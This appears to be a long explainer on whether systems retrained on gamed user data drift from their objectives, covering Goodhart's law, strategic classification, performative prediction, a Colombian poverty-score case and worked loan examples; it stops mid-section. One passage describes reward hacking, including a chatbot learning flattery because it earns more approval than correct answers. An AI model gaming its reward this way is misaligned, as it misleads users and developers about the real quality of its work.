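# Whether AI systems retrained in response to user gaming drift from their intended objective

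## The update loop, gaming and Goodhart's law

Developers usually keep updating AI systems after release. A bank refits its credit model on recent borrowers, an email provider retrains its spam filter on messages that slipped through, and a company with a chatbot trains the next version partly on conversations and ratings that the current one collected. Borrowers want loans and spammers want their mail to arrive, so some change what they do or report to get a better result, and the next round of training includes data on this changed behaviour. Retraining may bring the system back to what its developer wanted, or it may train the system to optimise for something easier to measure.

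The process is a loop with four steps:

1. The developer deploys a system, such as a model that scores loan applicants.
2. People respond. They change what they do, or what they disclose, because of how the system treats them.
3. Their behaviour becomes data: applications, repayments, clicks, ratings.
4. The developer fits the system again on that data, which is what retraining means, and deploys the result.

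Standard machine learning assumes that new cases will resemble the training cases, but in this loop the model itself changes them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and observes that practitioners routinely deal with the resulting shift in the data by retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field that grew from that paper, describes the loop as two alternating steps, in which someone optimises the model and then deployment shifts the data. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a refused loan can damage the applicant's finances, and the next model will train on data that reflect the damage. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes such loops from "adversarial" ones, in which people react to the decision rule and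 so influence the feedback. It also warns that the effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) use the term "industry approach" for the usual commercial practice of keeping the rule secret and updating it periodically. They object that secrets leak, some regulations demand disclosure, and feedback can be slow (a social media platform may need years to find out that foreign actors gamed its ranking). They add that the back and forth between the developer and the public may never settle.

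### What counts as gaming

An intended objective is what someone wants a system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A lender's intended objective is to lend to people who will repay. Nobody can observe in advance who will repay, so the lender relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the objective's place, such as a credit score. A proxy is a check when passing it decides the outcome, as with a minimum score.

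People can raise a score by gaming or by improvement. Gaming changes what the lender measures without changing the quality it stands for, while improvement changes the measure by changing that quality. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of gaming. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might be tempted to count books. Parents who heard about this could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

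Many cases are harder to classify as gaming or improvement. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Saving counts as improvement, whatever the motive, if the habit makes someone a safer borrower, but it is gaming if they leave the money there for a month and withdraw it once the loan arrives.

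Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this intuition into a definition. Suppose a software company screens applicants partly on their open-source contributions, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has encouraged improvement. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions leave skill where it was. The same data fit both stories. For a decision rule $f$ and true quality $Y$, the improvement that the rule encourages is

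$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

A positive value means the rule encourages improvement, and a zero or negative value counts as gaming. Because the value is an average over everyone, a rule can have a positive value even when many individuals game it.

Miller and colleagues show that whether a rule encourages gaming or improvement depends on how hard each change is to make, as well as on whether the rule uses symptoms or causes of quality. An exam mark does not make anyone a better engineer, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark, a rule based only on marks will still produce better engineers. To tell whether a rule encourages gaming or improvement, a developer needs to know what causes what and how hard each change is for people, and logged data alone is often not enough to establish either. Gaming is normally bad from the operator's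 point of view, but Miller and colleagues cite scholars who defend it as a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over the rules that govern them.

Drift is a gap between what a system does and its intended objective that grows over successive updates. Gaming can occur without drift, since a system that people game to the same extent every year is flawed but isn't drifting. A system can also drift even if every user is honest.

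### When the model does the gaming

Gaming can occur even when users are honest, because a model in training can earn reward by means its developer did not intend. Researchers call this gaming too, but the more precise term is reward hacking. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), an explainer for data professionals, retells two often-cited cases. A robot trained to move quickly learned to make itself very tall and fall over, which covered the distance faster than walking. A simulated racing boat went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Neither case requires an intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

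The developers in those examples wrote the reward themselves, so users played no part. A developer can also build the reward from users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a high rating, and the same process then applies. If a flattering answer earns more approval than a correct one, training will favour flattery.

User gaming and reward hacking can look alike to a developer, because in both cases the logged proxy rises while quality does not. If a chatbot's approval ratings climb as its answers get worse, a group of users may be giving approval strategically to push the next version in a direction they like, or everyone may have rated sincerely and the model may have picked up a manner that people enjoy. Removing the dishonest raters fixes the first problem but not the second. Similarly, a better reward won't stop a loan applicant from overstating their income. User gaming enters the loop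 when people respond to a deployed system, and reward hacking enters when the developer retrains it, so a system can suffer from both at once.

### Goodhart's law

TDWI treats the robot and the boat as examples of Goodhart's law, and Hardt and colleagues treat the unread books the same way. Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, describes the law's origin in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

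Goodhart stated the law at a conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975. The bank identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the first to mention it. The original wording was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following earlier work by Keith Hoskin. Attributions have since become less precise, and Björkegren and colleagues, for example, credit the popular idea directly to Goodhart's 1975 paper.

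Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, while Strathern's is about the measure itself. In the 1970s money could still be counted, but the link between the count and inflation failed. That link had been real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law is about real regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. McIntyre quotes a reference book's account of the mechanism, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so pressure on one kind of money moves business into another. Strathern's sentence applies much more widely, to exam grades, audits and hospital league tables. It is also more absolute, because Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse, whereas in the popular version the measure simply stops being good.

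Goodhart's 1975 wording fits machine learning models better. A trained model is a set of observed statistical regularities, and using it to make decisions puts pressure on them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) uses the 1975 wording.

Neither sentence is much of a theory. Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited empirical observation. It doesn't quantify the collapse or cover what happens when the authority notices it and picks a new rule, which is what retraining amounts to. Later writers, including Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, have split the law into several distinct failures. Goodhart also observes that an authority that has set a target often wants to show that it has met it, and so may ignore manipulation it notices. A company whose approval ratings are rising has a similar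 reason not to investigate the cause.

### A model of people who respond to a rule

Turning Goodhart's law into a prediction about who will game a system, and by how much, requires a model of the people being judged. "Strategic Classification", by Hardt and colleagues, supplied the model that most later work builds on and gave the field its name. The field studies classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money changing their features to get a better decision.

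The model is a game in which the developer moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which accepts ($+1$) or rejects ($-1$). A person whose true features are $x$ then picks the features $y$ to present, and picks those that maximise benefit minus the cost of change:

$$f(y) - c(x, y).$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale, so a person changes features only if the change costs less than 2. Anyone who is indifferent doesn't change. The developer's payoff is the share of people classified correctly, judged on their original features. The model assumes that changing features never alters a person's true quality, so every change is gaming.

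Because the developer knows how people will respond, it can look for the rule that performs best after they have responded. This rule is called the commitment optimum because the developer has to announce it and stick to it. How hard it is to find depends on what it costs people to change their state. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where moving from one state to another costs the difference between what the two states cost to reach (a household going from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books). The solution is a cut-off on the cost scale, shifted to allow for the cost people will bear to change their state. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they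 described as only roughly right. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming, though the spammers' responses were simulated from the cost model rather than observed.

### The loan example

In a hypothetical example, a lender wants to accept every applicant whose true quality, expressed as a score, is 50 or above. A loan is worth 10 to an applicant. Inflating the score costs the applicant 1 per point and does not change their true quality.

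The lender announces a cut-off of 50. An applicant whose true score is 45 can buy 5 points for 5 and receive a loan worth 10, so that applicant inflates. At 41 it costs 9 and is still worthwhile. At 39 it would cost 11, and the applicant gives up. Everyone from 40 up therefore gets a loan. (Someone at exactly 40 gains nothing either way and, by the convention above, would stay put. The borderline cases make no difference to what follows.)

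The lender can fix this by raising the cut-off by the most points an applicant would buy to get a loan, which gives $50 + 10/1 = 60$. An applicant at 45 would now need 15 points and doesn't buy them, while one at 52 needs 8 and does.

| True quality | Announced cut-off of 50 | Announced cut-off of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | No loan | No loan |
| 40 to 50 | Inflates to 50, gets a loan | No loan |
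| 50 to 60 | Gets a loan, pays nothing extra | Inflates to 60, gets a loan |
| Above 60 | Gets a loan, pays nothing extra | Gets a loan, pays nothing extra |

Accuracy is back to where it was before anyone gamed the score. The popular version of Goodhart's law, taken literally, is therefore false here, because the score is a target and still sorts applicants perfectly. Goodhart's own wording fits better, since the old regularity, that a displayed 55 means a true 55, has collapsed. A new regularity has replaced it, and the lender can use it just as well.

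The remedy burdens some qualified people. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. With the cut-off at 50, the lender makes 600 loans, 100 of them to unqualified people, who together spend 500 on inflating their scores (an average of 5 each). With the cut-off at 60, the lender makes 500 loans, all to qualified people, and total spending on inflation is still 500. The 100 qualified applicants between 50 and 60 now do all of that spending, though they didn't need to inflate their scores under the old rule. If they don't, they will be rejected, because their true scores are below the new cut-off.

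Hennessy and Goodhart find the same pattern when a model predicts a number and there is no cut-off. Everyone then inflates their data, and by the same amount if the cost depends only on the size of the inflation. The statistician can cancel this by lowering the model's constant term. The predictions are then as good as with honest data, but people still bear the cost of manipulation and gain nothing from it.

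The example depends on all applicants facing the same cost to inflate their scores. If some could do it at half the cost, they would clear the 60 mark from a true score of 40, and no single cut-off would sort both groups correctly. The lender also has to know the cost, and the applicants have to know the rule. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, reports that the literature generally makes these assumptions and calls them unrealistic in places, because people differ in their ability to adapt and seldom have full information about the rule that judges them. The example is therefore best read as a favourable case, in which a single well-chosen correction undoes the damage.

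### Colombia's poverty score

The loan example yields a testable prediction that gaming should leave a gap in scores on the failing side of a cut-off and a cluster on the passing side. With the cut-off at 50, no applicant in the example displays a score between 40 and 50, and a tenth of all applicants display exactly 50.

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) found a very similar pattern in Colombia. From 1994 to 2003 the government ran a Census of the Poor, which gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on housing, utilities, education and demographics. Urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance, so a lower score was better for them. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, and municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover examined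 about 18 million individual urban records.

Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, the distribution of scores shows a sharp drop exactly at 47, with too many families just below the line and too few just above it, and the drop grew over the following years. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a stake in the answers, produce a smooth curve when scored with the same formula. Camacho and Conover also checked whether the formula itself generates a jump at 47 and whether municipalities had moved on to poorer neighbourhoods, but the evidence supported neither explanation.

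The evidence points mostly to gaming by officials. The model would predict gaming by the families being scored, and there were stories of families hiding their assets or borrowing each other's children for the interview. But in one municipality, the records show that about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were interviewed on a single day, all with the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and all with a score of 31. Across the country, roughly 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the eligibility cutoff. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before a vote, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for support. Benefit minus cost still matters, but for whoever controls the data, who in this case was usually not the person being scored.

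Households sometimes game the system themselves. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) document sizeable bunching at a welfare threshold in Georgia and trace it to manipulation by households. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey.

Camacho and Conover estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that about three million Colombians had their scores changed, around a third of the number who should have qualified, with a financial impact of about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that this was not necessarily all waste, since some of the people whose scores officials lowered may have been in real need that the formula missed. Colombia's score was a fixed formula, not a trained model, so the episode is evidence of gaming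 but little evidence of what repeated retraining would have done. The government did replace the rule once, when it began a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite later research documenting manipulation of the new system too, this time by individuals.

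## Where repeated retraining settles

Colombia replaced its poverty formula once in nine years. A company that refits a model every month changes its rule far more often, and people respond to each new version. The model may eventually stop changing, or it may keep changing for as long as the company retrains it. Even if it settles, the final model may be worse than another the company could have deployed.

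### Repeated risk minimisation

Perdomo and colleagues analyse a simple version of the process, which they call repeated risk minimisation. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the data that people generate while that model is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, or error, on a data point $z$. In each round the developer deploys the current model, collects the resulting data, and picks the model with the lowest average loss on that data:

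$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable point is a model that is already the best fit to the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data produces the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends largely on how strongly the model affects the data. Perdomo and colleagues capture this with a sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. (They measure movement by the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.) Two properties of the loss matter as well. Its curvature $c$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around the best fit, and its smoothness $s$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Retraining converges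 to a single stable point whenever

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon s}{c} < 1.$$

The proof shows that each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the distance at least halves each round, so ten rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold. The theory assumes that people respond to each model with no memory of earlier ones, a simplification that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* states explicitly.

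If any of these conditions fails, retraining can fail too. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model makes a single prediction between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is one half or more, and 1 if it is less. A congestion forecast might work like this if drivers avoid a road when heavy traffic is forecast and crowd onto it otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, with a squared error of 1 each time, the maximum possible. A prediction fixed at one half would have a squared error of 0.25.

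Abrupt responses of this kind are common, because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where a pupil's chance of graduating jumps if the predicted chance falls below the cut-off for extra help. A tiny change in the model can then greatly affect a pupil near the cut-off, which violates the assumption that small changes in the model have small effects.

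Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, starting from data on 18,357 borrowers. The simulated borrowers could alter three of their ten recorded features, including the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when these features were hard to change and failed to converge when they were easy to change. Only the setting where changes were hardest met the condition $\rho < 1$, so retraining can work in cases the theorem doesn't cover. However, the simulation used a formula that shifted every borrower's features by the same amount, which makes gaming much easier to correct for.

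### Why a stable point need not be the best model

Retraining can stop too early. In the earlier loan example, a true score of 50 makes an applicant qualified, and anyone will buy up to 10 extra points. The lender starts with a cut-off of 50 and finds a cluster of applicants displaying exactly 50, almost all of them unqualified. The lender raises the cut-off to 51 to exclude them, and the next applicants cluster at 51.

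The cut-off climbs in this way until it reaches 55. The cluster there contains applicants with true scores from 45 to 55, half of them qualified, so excluding it would do as much harm as good. A lender who moves the cut-off only when the data show a gain will stay at 55 and keep making 50 bad loans per 1,000 applicants. A cut-off of 60 would prevent all of these bad loans, but the lender can't learn this from data collected at 55, because nobody has yet responded to a cut-off of 60.

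The cut-off of 60 is the commitment optimum. In the notation above, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where changing $\theta$ changes the data as well as the fit. To confirm that a model is stable, a developer needs only the data that model induces. To confirm that it is the optimum, the developer has to know how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would induce. This is why ordinary retraining looks for stable points.

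The optimum can also lie on the other side. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Suppose two groups of borrowers start with repayment rates of 0.7 and 0.3. The model predicts $0.5 + \theta$ for the first group and $0.5 - \theta$ for the second, and these predictions raise the first group's rate by $0.2\theta$ and lower the second's by the same amount. Retraining settles at $\theta = 0.25$, where the predictions match the repayment rates. But the squared error is lowest at $\theta = 0.33$. The predictions there exaggerate the difference between the groups, but they also widen it, and repayment is easier to predict when its rate is further from 0.5.

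A lender could reach the commitment optimum by charging the second group interest rates that push more of them into default. Its predictions would be more accurate, but few lenders would want that outcome. The commitment optimum is only the best rule for the chosen loss, which is itself a proxy for what the lender wants.

Perdomo and colleagues do limit how far apart the two kinds of solution can be. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most $a$, then

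$$\lVert \theta_{\text{optimum}} - \theta_{\text{stable}} \rVert \le \frac{2a\varepsilon}{c}.$$

A developer loses little by settling for a stable point when people respond weakly, because $\varepsilon$ is then small, but the bound is too loose to rule out a large loss when they respond strongly.

### When the model's influence is strong

Strong responses also make stable points hard to find. For $\rho$ above 1, stable points still exist under mild conditions, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even when $\rho$ is barely above 1, the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. They also show that any method that relies on refitting the model to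 induced data needs exponentially many refits in the worst case, so a better retraining schedule won't solve the problem in general.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the developer use more than one model. They use "no-regret" learning algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. The developer runs such an algorithm for many rounds, keeps every model it produces, and draws one at random for each new case. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable however people respond, even abruptly. No single model would have done noticeably better across all the data the mixture generates, so the developer has no reason to retrain.

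The proof is short because the hard part was already known. A no-regret algorithm keeps its guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. People responding to a deployed model are no harder to handle than that opponent, so the guarantee holds for them too.

Repeated retraining settles if the loss has enough curvature and the developer fits each model to all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch. In the congestion example, the forecasts then swing less and less as they approach one half.

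The first version of this result could require very many deployments. In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They give a method that needs roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ is how far from perfectly stable the mixture may be. When high precision matters, no method can do much better in the worst case. If $\rho$ is 1 or less, the developer can also average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

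These are strong results about stability, but they don't solve the loan problem. A stable mixture, like a stable model, is only the best fit to the data it induces, and Farina and Perdomo state that it need not be optimal. The practical algorithms they cover also need convex losses, such as those of linear and logistic regression, so the guarantees don't extend to training a neural network. And a method whose computation grows with the number of parameters would be impractical for a model with billions of them.

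### When people differ in gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what a developer loses at a stable point when some people are better at gaming than others. Each person shows the developer

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma.$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's true quality, $\gamma$ is their gaming ability, and $m$ is how easily anyone can manipulate $x$. The developer assigns each person a value $y = \beta x + \beta_0$, such as a credit limit or a search ranking, and wants $y$ to be as close as possible to $\eta$. The larger the weight $\beta$, the more people inflate $x$.

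One way to justify the equation is to suppose that people want a high $y$ and that the effort of inflating $x$ equals the square of the number of points added, divided by $2m\gamma$. Each extra point is worth $\beta$ but takes more effort than the last. A person stops when the effort of adding another point equals $\beta$, which happens after $m\beta\gamma$ points.

If everyone had the same $\gamma$, everyone would inflate by the same amount and the developer could subtract it, as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician does by lowering the constant term. When $\gamma$ varies, subtraction no longer works. For example, suppose one person has a quality of 60 and can't game, while another has a quality of 50 and $m\gamma = 10$. Under a rule with $\beta = 1$ they both display 60, and no rule based on $x$ can tell them apart, however often the developer retrains it. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the second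 person would display 55 and the difference would be visible again.

The developer therefore faces a trade-off. A high $\beta$ makes full use of the data but encourages gaming, which makes the data less informative. Frankel and Kartik divide the total error into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain under the best possible linear use of $x$. Misallocation is the extra error from using $x$ less well than that. At a stable point misallocation is zero, because the rule is the best fit to its own data.

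If the developer lowers $\beta$ slightly from there, misallocation barely rises at first, because it was at its minimum and a curve is flat at the bottom. Information loss falls immediately because people game less, so the total error falls. Frankel and Kartik prove that the commitment optimum always puts less weight on $x$ than any stable point with a positive weight, whether or not gaming ability is correlated with quality.

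This conclusion depends on the developer's goal, and it can reverse if gaming ability is itself valuable, as it may be when a college wants students who know how to prepare for a test. The model also leaves out the burden of gaming on the people who do it, and it covers only linear rules.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are a derivation from Frankel and Kartik's equations. Suppose that quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, that the intercept $\beta_0$ keeps the average error at zero, and that the developer eventually finds out each person's true quality, as a lender finds out who repaid. Let

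$$k = \frac{m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}.$$

This is the variation that gaming adds to $x$ when $\beta = 1$, relative to the variation in true quality. (Frankel and Kartik use the square root of this number.)

To retrain, the developer regresses true quality on the $x$ values that people displayed under the current rule. The new weight is the covariance of $\eta$ and $x$ divided by the variance of $x$:

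$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\eta) + m^2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)} = \frac{1}{1 + k\beta^2}.$$

The average squared error of a rule once people have responded to it, in units of $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$, is

$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + k\beta^4.$$

The first term of $L$ is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. The stable point satisfies $k\beta^3 = 1 - \beta$, while the optimum, where the slope of $L$ is zero, satisfies $2k\beta^3 = 1 - \beta$. The extra factor of 2 appears because a developer who commits to a rule accounts for the additional gaming that a higher weight causes, while a developer who retrains treats the gaming in the data as fixed.

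| Rule | Weight, $k = 1$ | Loss, $k = 1$ | Weight, $k = 9$ | Loss, $k = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (fitted before any gaming) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Where retraining ends up | 0.68 | 0.318 | Alternates: 0.87, 0.13 | Alternates: 5.24, 0.76 |
| Stable point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.40 | 0.596 |
| Commitment optimum | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.33 | 0.556 |
| Ignoring the data | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $k = 1$, retraining works quite well. The weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and the swings shrink until it settles at 0.68. This removes about two thirds of the naive rule's error. The optimum would cut the remaining error by 9%.

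With $k = 9$ the weight goes from 1 to 0.1, then 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and it never settles. A high weight leads to so much gaming that $x$ becomes almost useless, so the next regression gives it a low weight. People then stop gaming, the data become clean again, and the next regression restores the high weight. Looking only at the training data would mislead a developer, because every second model has an expected loss of 0.13 on the data that produced it and 5.24 after deployment. The average loss over the cycle is 3, three times the loss from ignoring the data.

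Retraining settles from any starting weight when $k$ is below 4, but when $k$ is above 4 it ends up alternating between two values unless it starts exactly at the one weight that retraining leaves unchanged. If the weight alternates between $a$ and $b$, then $a = 1/(1+kb^2)$ and $b = 1/(1+ka^2)$, which together imply that $a + b = 1$ and $ab = 1/k$. Two different numbers can satisfy both of these equations only if $k$ is greater than 4.

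In this example, the cycle raises the loss far more than the gap between the stable point and the optimum does. Training on all past data would end the cycle and bring the weight to 0.40 and the loss to 0.596, only 7% above the optimum's 0.556.

The gap can be much larger when the people who game most also have the lowest quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also skimp on product quality. They show that when $k$ is just above 1/16 and the negative correlation between gaming and quality approaches its maximum, the stable point becomes hardly better than ignoring the data, while the optimum becomes almost perfect. This case is extreme, but it means the 7% and 9% above don't indicate how much a developer loses in general.

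### Why the optimum is hard to keep

A developer who finds the commitment optimum has to keep it even when retraining appears to improve on it. For $k = 9$, the optimum is a weight of one third, with a loss of 0.556. A regression on fresh data collected under this rule gives a weight of 0.5 and an apparent loss of 0.5, which looks like a gain. Once the developer deploys the new weight and people respond, the loss is 0.81. Further retraining leads back into the cycle. An engineer who judges models by their fit to recent data would make this mistake every time and would find no sign of the higher loss in the data beforehand.

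Competition makes commitment harder still. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that use it fully. Borrowers respond to what banks in general reward, so one bank's restraint does little to reduce gaming. A market with many lenders can therefore be expected to settle at the stable point, and reaching the optimum might take government intervention or collusion. A dominant search engine or marketplace can commit more easily, since websites and sellers tailor their behaviour to its rule in particular.

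### Simulations of the industry approach

The worked example has one feature and a developer who corrects the intercept perfectly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a harder version to test the industry approach of periodic retraining. In the latest version of the simulation, from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a policymaker sets payments based on three behaviours. The first is by far the best predictor of the right payment but also the easiest to manipulate. A random half of the people can manipulate all three behaviours at a tenth of the cost the other half face.

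A standard regression fitted before any gaming has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data. When people respond to it, the error rises to about 4,200. Retraining on the resulting data removes nearly all the weight from the first behaviour and reduces the error to about 1,490. The next round restores the weight, and the error returns to about 4,200. After a thousand rounds the rule is still alternating, with errors of 8,401 and 1,101. Each of these rules has an error below 2 on its own training data. A rule that anticipates how people will respond has an error of 6.86.

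Paying everyone the same amount, which uses no data, would give an error of about 10, based on the variances that Björkegren and colleagues specify. Retraining's error is more than a hundred times larger than that, while the best rule's is only about a third smaller. Gaming removes so much of the information in this simulation that the better rule's main benefit is avoiding the very large errors that retraining produces.

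The simulation's parameters are extreme. For the first behaviour alone, they correspond to a $k$ of about 180 in the worked example, far above the threshold of 4. Björkegren and colleagues say they chose them to illustrate a case where manipulation has a large effect, so the simulation shows how badly retraining can fail but isn't evidence of how often it does. The simulated people also know the exact rule and respond fully before each update, whereas the industry approach relies partly on keeping the rule secret.

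Their 2020 version also tried retraining on all past data. In that version, the people best at gaming had high values of the first behaviour, so its errors are not directly comparable with the later ones. The error fell from 3,961 to 626 after one update, 8.4 after two and 4.4 after three. It was 2.1 after a hundred updates and 1.96 after a thousand, compared with 1.94 for the rule that anticipates gaming. Most of the improvement came in the first three updates, although, as Björkegren and colleagues emphasise, a policymaker would have to announce more than a thousand rules to get close to equilibrium. The remaining gap matters more for a lender who retrains monthly, since a hundred updates would take more than eight years.

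The online appendix to the newest version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), reports less favourable results for retraining. A variant that dampens the swings still takes several rounds to stabilise, and the rule it settles on performs worse than the one that anticipates gaming.

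## How the speed and method of retraining change the outcome

The results in the previous section mostly assume that people finish responding to each model before the developer fits the next one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that the standard theory doesn't specify how long this takes, and that loan applicants would in practice learn to respond only gradually. A lender could therefore try to retrain faster than applicants adapt. It could also keep its schedule and change how it fits each new model.

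### Lenders and borrowers who copy what pays

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, study speed in a market with many lenders and many borrowers. Nobody in their model works out a best response. Both sides follow replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory under which strategies that pay above average spread and the rest decline. If $x_i$ is the share of lenders using strategy $i$, $f_i$ is what that strategy pays and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff among lenders, the share changes at the rate

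$$\dot{x}_i = r\,x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}).$$

The constant $r$ sets how fast lenders adapt relative to borrowers, whose equations are the same but without $r$.

Good borrowers would repay a loan and bad borrowers would not. A good borrower can apply as they are or pay to overqualify, which means raising their score beyond what a moderate lender asks for. A bad borrower can fake a better score cheaply or pay more to improve, which turns them into someone who would repay. Lenders choose a moderate or a strict threshold, with these results:

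| | Good, applies as they are | Good, overqualifies | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, suffers a default | Accepts |
| Strict lender | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

In the main example, half the borrowers are good. A loan is worth 50 to a borrower, faking costs 1, and overqualifying or improving costs 5. A lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default.

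From every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried, this market ends with all lenders strict, all good borrowers overqualifying and all bad borrowers faking. The lenders' decisions are then perfectly accurate. But good borrowers pay for qualifications they didn't need in order to repay, and bad borrowers have no reason to improve, because a strict lender would reject them anyway. (They fake only because the model leaves out the option of doing nothing. Couto and colleagues note that adding it would make no difference to lenders or good borrowers.)

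If moderate lenders can always detect faking, which changes only one cell of the table, 96% of starting points lead to a market where lenders are moderate, good borrowers apply as they are and bad borrowers improve. Strict lenders lose out because they still turn away good borrowers but no longer have fewer defaults than moderate lenders. However, Couto and colleagues consider perfect detection a very strong assumption.

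They also tried algorithmic recourse, which tells rejected applicants how they could qualify. Moderate lenders again miss the fakers, but strict lenders now accept bad borrowers who improve. When strategies start evenly split, all bad borrowers end up improving, but about 65% of lenders are strict, so good borrowers still overqualify.

If the market instead starts with mostly moderate lenders and mostly improving borrowers, it cycles. Moderate lending encourages faking, and the losses push some lenders to become strict. This makes bad borrowers improve, and lenders become moderate again because strict ones miss out on good borrowers. With the payoffs above, the market cycles around a point where 92% of lenders are moderate and 20% of bad borrowers fake. Couto and colleagues consider this better than both the baseline and the outcome with 65% strict lenders.

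### Why faster lenders can do worse

Without detection or recourse, the market can also settle into unpunished faking, where lenders are moderate, good borrowers apply as they are and bad borrowers fake successfully. This lasts only if the profit on good borrowers covers the losses from defaults. When it does, a single lender that turned strict would have nobody to lend to, because no good borrower would have overqualified.

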